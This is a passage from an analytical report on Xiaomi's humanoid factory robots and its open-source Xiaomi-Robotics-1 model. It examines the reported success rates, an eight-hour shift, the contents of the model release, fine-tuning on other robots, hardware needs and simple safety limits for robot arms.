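Some press coverage overstates the link. Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, follows the factory figures with Xiaomi-Robotics-1's 100,000 hours of training data and concludes that Xiaomi feeds data from its own production back into its robots. Xiaomi may do that for the factory robots. But the 100,000 hours come from people using handheld grippers, and only some of those hours come from industrial sites. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, lists the same 100,000 hours next to the 98% and calls them "robot data".

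### What 98% means next to 99%

At its July success rate of 98%, the robot would fail 20 times in 1,000 operations, twice as often as workers with a 99% rate. Its March rate implied 98 failures in 1,000. With one operation every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 operations, so the robot would fail roughly eight times per shift, compared with four for workers. Its success rate on the two newer jobs is 90%, much further from the workers' 99%.

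It isn't certain that the two rates measure the same thing. IT之家 gives a success rate for the robot's work on both sides, but a pass rate for the workers. If the robot succeeds only when both sides are right, and the sides fail independently, its success rate $p$ on one side is

$$p=\sqrt{0.98}\approx 0.99.$$

The robot would then match the workers if their 99% is for each side separately, but would fail twice as often as they do if the 99% is for both sides together.

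Human help could make a larger difference. Suppose a robot finishes 950 of 1,000 operations alone, staff rescue another 30 and 20 fail. The success rate is 95% if rescues count as failures, 98% if they count as successes and about 98% if they are left out of the total. Christa points out that Xiaomi hasn't said whether its figure accounts for rework or human intervention, how many cycles it covers or what counts as an error. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* adds that the July announcement gives no cycle time, uptime or level of autonomy.

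The published figures are as follows, including those from a longer test in November:

| | Nuts, March | Nuts, July | Panels, July | Crates, July | Panels, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90.2% | 98% | 90% | 90% | Not given |
| Length of run | 3 hours | Not given | 15-minute video | Not given | 8 hours |
| Cycle time | 76 seconds | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
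| Number of attempts | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Human help | Autonomous run | Not given | Not given | Remote takeover available | Staff did not step in |

The 76-second cycle time comes from the March test, although Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, puts it next to the 98% success rate in a headline. Xiaomi may have kept the same pace in July, since the factory still has to keep up production. But a robot can make fewer mistakes by taking longer over each nut, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a cycle time.

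The March figures suggest about 142 attempts, based on three hours at 76 seconds each, and 129 successes in 143 attempts would round to the reported 90.2%. If the July run was of similar length, the robot would have failed about three times. The improvement since March would then be very unlikely to be luck, but a 95% interval for the July rate would run from 94% to 99%, too wide for Xiaomi to tell whether the robot was as reliable as its workers or much less reliable.

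Xiaomi would need about 2,300 operations by robots and as many by workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 98% and 99%. The robots could do that many in 49 hours, so after four months in the factory, Xiaomi could easily have enough data. Publishing the number of operations would show whether the data can distinguish the two rates.

Lei may also have chosen the jobs that were going best. In March, Xiaomi was testing the robots at a station that fits the emblem to the front of the car, but his July post gave no success rate for that job. Lu Weibing, another Xiaomi executive, told CNBC that the robots in the trial weren't doing an official job and were "more like the interns", according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

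### An eight-hour shift

Xiaomi showed a new generation of the humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, where the robot handed out bouquets. eWeek reports that the robots were still prototypes for internal testing and that the robotics business had no outside revenue. In October, Xiaomi presented a robotic hand with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). According to 量子位, the company based the hand's design on the movements of assembly workers and analysed 1,827 of the factory's written work procedures to train it.

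On 3 November, Xiaomi announced that its robots had sorted console panels for eight hours, their first full shift. According to 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026), the new-generation robot did the work and met the station's needs for the whole day. 量子位 describes two humanoids working side by side. When one ran low on power, it left to charge and the other covered for it. Driverless carts delivered the panels. When the robots had filled a batch, the loaded cart drove off and an empty one took its place without anyone calling them. If a panel jammed, the robot pulled it back a little, changed the angle of its wrist and tried again.

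Safety staff stood by and never had to step in. This is the most useful new information because it answers part of the question about takeovers, at least for this one run. When a panel fell, a smaller wheeled robot picked it up without human help, though the drop was presumably still a failed placement. Maxam, citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek, notes that Xiaomi gave neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate. The parts are hard to count in the long video of the shift because it runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed.

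The shift shows that the system can run for a working day and recover from common problems. We can't tell from it whether the success rate on the panel job has risen above July's 90%, because a robot that fails one placement in ten could also get through eight hours, though more slowly, if it detected and corrected its failures.

### Other humanoids in car factories

About two weeks before Xiaomi's July announcement, the American company Figure had its Figure 03 humanoid sort parts at a BMW factory. 辛 considers the panel job equally difficult and says Xiaomi's robot was more stable over long periods, citing the 15 minutes of uncut video Xiaomi released. Video length is weak evidence of stability because it also depends on what each company chose to publish. 辛 gives no success rate for Figure 03, so the two robots can't be ranked.

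Xiaomi has a practical advantage because it owns the factory. 量子位 argues that BMW can lend Figure a workstation but would hesitate to open its production systems to an outside company. Xiaomi could connect its robots directly to the software that schedules parts and carts. Some of the smoothness of the eight-hour shift probably comes from that connection rather than from better control of the robot's hands.

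In November, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is below Xiaomi's 98% for nuts and above its 90% for panels. Picking and packing is more like the panel job than the nut job, but it would be much easier than fitting soft panels into narrow slots if the parts were rigid and the containers roomy. Without the same parts, pace and rules for counting failures, the three percentages don't show which company has the better robot.

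## What Xiaomi made public in August 2026 and what it kept

On 5 August 2026, Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Other laboratories can now train the model on their own robots and check at least some of the simulation results. They can't repeat the experiments on handheld-gripper data, because Xiaomi has not released the recordings.

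### What the release contains

The release covers the steps from post-training on a real robot to deployment and includes code for running the benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026). TechNode reports the same scope.

The August "post-training" code is probably for training the model on data from a particular robot, not for Xiaomi's whole second stage. According to the *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* project page, Xiaomi released a "complete post-training pipeline" for its previous model, and that pipeline had this purpose. A laboratory can use the August code to train on its own recordings, but it can't rerun Xiaomi's second stage without Xiaomi's robot data.

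Neither account of the release lists the checkpoints (the saved sets of weights that people download) or specifies which of the three model sizes Xiaomi included. The previous release, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, gives some idea of what to expect. In May, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page offered six checkpoints of that model, the pre-trained network and five that Xiaomi had trained for particular simulation tests. Users need to know which kind they have because a network specialised in one simulated robot is probably a poor starting point for a real arm, while a general network has to train on a benchmark's demonstrations before it can do well there.

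The two accounts don't give a licence either, and a company needs one before it can build a product on the model. Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, the scene-editing model from December, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026). That licence allows commercial use and modification, but it doesn't cover Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

### What stayed at Xiaomi

In its July report, Xiaomi promised to release code and checkpoints, and 每经网's *小米发布具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported that the company had promised to open the code and weights "fully" soon. Xiaomi never promised to release the data. The August announcement doesn't include the 100,000 hours of handheld recordings, the 7,200 hours of robot recordings, the labelling software or the pre-training code.

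0dev's *Xiaomi Open-Sources Embodied AI Foundation Model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says Xiaomi released its "complete training pipeline". But Xiaomi's own description starts at post-training, so it leaves out pre-training, which is the longest stage and the one that makes the model unusual.

Without the recordings, nobody outside Xiaomi can measure how often the machine-written descriptions are wrong, or check whether the four "new" tasks already appear in the recordings. Xiaomi may have good reasons to keep them, since they probably cost a lot, competitors would like to have them, and many show the insides of people's homes.

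Xiaomi could let outsiders test the main claim without releasing any private footage. It has already trained 5B-parameter networks with no handheld data, with 2,500 hours and with 20,000 hours, and given them the same post-training. If it published those checkpoints, a laboratory could run all three on its own robot and see whether success rises with more handheld data, as it did in Xiaomi's tests. Neither account of the release mentions these checkpoints.

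### Training the model on another robot

A laboratory that wants one table-mounted arm to push paper into a printer would start from a general checkpoint and record demonstrations by teleoperation. Xiaomi's smaller dataset for its own printer task had 10.3 hours, which is a reasonable first target, though an arm that Xiaomi never used may need more.

The laboratory then has to convert its recordings to the shared action format. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* defines the movement for robots as

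$$a_{t+i}=T_t^{-1}\,\hat T_{t+i},$$

where $T_t$ is the gripper's current pose, measured from the robot's base, and $\hat T_{t+i}$ is the target pose $i$ steps later. The hat is easy to overlook. A target is where the operator told the gripper to go, and the gripper may not get there.

The difference matters when the gripper pushes on something. Suppose the operator commands it to move 2 cm forward, but the paper resists and it moves only 0.5 cm. The recorded action is 2 cm if the laboratory logged targets and 0.5 cm if it logged only the positions the arm reached. An arm with a spring-like controller pushes harder the further it is from its target, so a network trained on the positions would push too weakly. A handheld gripper receives no commands, so its later position has to serve as the target. A network can therefore learn something about pushing from robot data that it can't learn from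 handheld data, provided the laboratory saved the commands.

The laboratory also has to rotate its gripper's axes to match Xiaomi's and mask the values for the second arm, the base and the waist. Xiaomi removed stretches in which its robots stood idle, because a network trained on many of them may learn to wait. People cut Xiaomi's robot videos into clips, and the Qwen3.5 VLM wrote the instructions. For ten hours of one task, a person could easily write them.

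#### Hardware and speed

The July report gives no computing time or memory requirement, but memory can be roughly estimated from the number of parameters. Running a model usually takes two bytes per parameter for the weights. Training the whole network with Adam, a standard method, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores gradients and running averages.

| Version | Memory for the weights | Memory to train every parameter |
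|---|---|---|
| 2B | 5 GB | 42 GB |
| 5B | 10 GB | 82 GB |
| 10B | 21 GB | 168 GB |

Neither column includes the memory needed for images and intermediate results. The 5B version should run on a good consumer graphics card, as its predecessor did in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. A laboratory would probably need several data-centre cards, or some way of spreading the memory load, to train it. Training only a small set of added parameters saves memory, but it worked far worse for GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa365.

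Xiaomi's asynchronous fine-tuning prepares the network for delays of up to about 200 milliseconds. A laboratory whose computer takes longer than that would have to train with longer prefixes, buy a faster graphics card or let the arm pause.

#### Safe operation

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has no section on safety. It reports success and progress, but not how often a robot hit something, dropped an object or came too close to a person. The two accounts of the August release don't mention operating limits or prohibited uses, although a licence or the repository's instructions may set some.

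A laboratory should therefore add its own protection. This is fairly easy because the network outputs target poses and a separate controller moves the arm. To keep the gripper below 25 cm per second, for instance, a program between the two can reject any target more than 0.83 cm from the previous one. It can also enforce a boundary around the table and stop the arm when the measured force is too high. These checks don't prevent mistakes such as releasing a glass where there is no shelf, so someone also has to watch the robot or test it at length with unbreakable objects.

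### Which results outsiders can check

| Experiment | What outsiders lack | What they can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with more handheld data | The recordings and pre-training code | Test the idea on other handheld data |
| Household jobs in new rooms | Xiaomi's robot data and the networks with less pre-training | Try a released model on similar jobs |
| Four new tasks | The 144 hours of demonstrations | Record their own and compare with π0.5 |
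| Simulation benchmarks | Possibly the checkpoints for each benchmark | Rerun the tests, after training on the official demonstrations if necessary |

The simulation results are the easiest to check, since everyone can use the same simulated kitchens and count successes the same way. If Xiaomi published a checkpoint for each benchmark, an outsider only needs to run the evaluation code. Otherwise the outsider has to train the model first, which is a large job for RoboCasa365 because it has 400 hours of demonstrations. Reproducing the VLABench result would also require the written reasoning that Xiaomi added to its training data.

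*Body and Soul*, which also used the model inside a larger system, partly checked Xiaomi's RoboCasa365 result with a rerun of 200 attempts. The two results match almost exactly, but this is partly luck, because the 95% interval for 200 attempts runs from 51% to 64%. Even the bottom of that range is above the best earlier model's result.

The most useful independent test would compare Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with π0.5 on a real robot arm that neither company used in training, because both models would have to learn to control unfamiliar hardware.

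### Two models that make training scenes

Xiaomi has also released two models that produce pictures for robot training but don't control robots. 辛 describes Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, from 15 July, as a general base for generating robot data. According to its model card (Xiaomi, 2026), at launch it could make images from text or other inputs, generate scenes, and change an existing scene with a function called "Transfer".

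In July, Xiaomi published U0's weights and the code for running it, along with a faster version called FlashAR, and promised a video version. By September, Xiaomi's model card also offered a smaller 4B version and two "Sequence" checkpoints, which can generate video or a series of images for the steps of a task.

There is no published evidence that Xiaomi used U0 to train Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The July report lists handheld recordings, robot recordings and image-text data, and doesn't mention generated scenes. The two models appeared a day apart, so U0 may have come too late to be used in training.

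Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, a 34-billion-parameter model, followed in December. It generates and edits scenes as a robot's head and wrist cameras would see them, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). Goodtech shows U1 changing the lighting of a sweeping task in the left, head and right views at once.

Editing several camera views is harder than editing one because the views have to agree. If a wooden floor becomes white tiles in the head camera's view, it must also become white tiles in the wrist cameras' views. The edit must also leave the broom where it was, because the new images are still paired with the original movement. An edit that shifted the handle 3 cm to the left would teach the robot to miss it by 3 cm. When the edit is accurate, one demonstration can provide training data for many rooms without being recorded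 again.

Xiaomi used U1 with Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in the December tests where edited recordings greatly improved the robot's success in unfamiliar places. A model of U1's size needs about 68 GB for its weights alone, but it can edit the recordings before training starts, so it doesn't have to run on the robot.

Other laboratories could try something very similar, because both models are public and the method needs only a few hours of real demonstrations per task. They should also compare it with changes that need less computation, such as random shifts in colour and brightness. Those might produce part of the improvement, and the December results don't show how much of it requires a 34-billion-parameter model.
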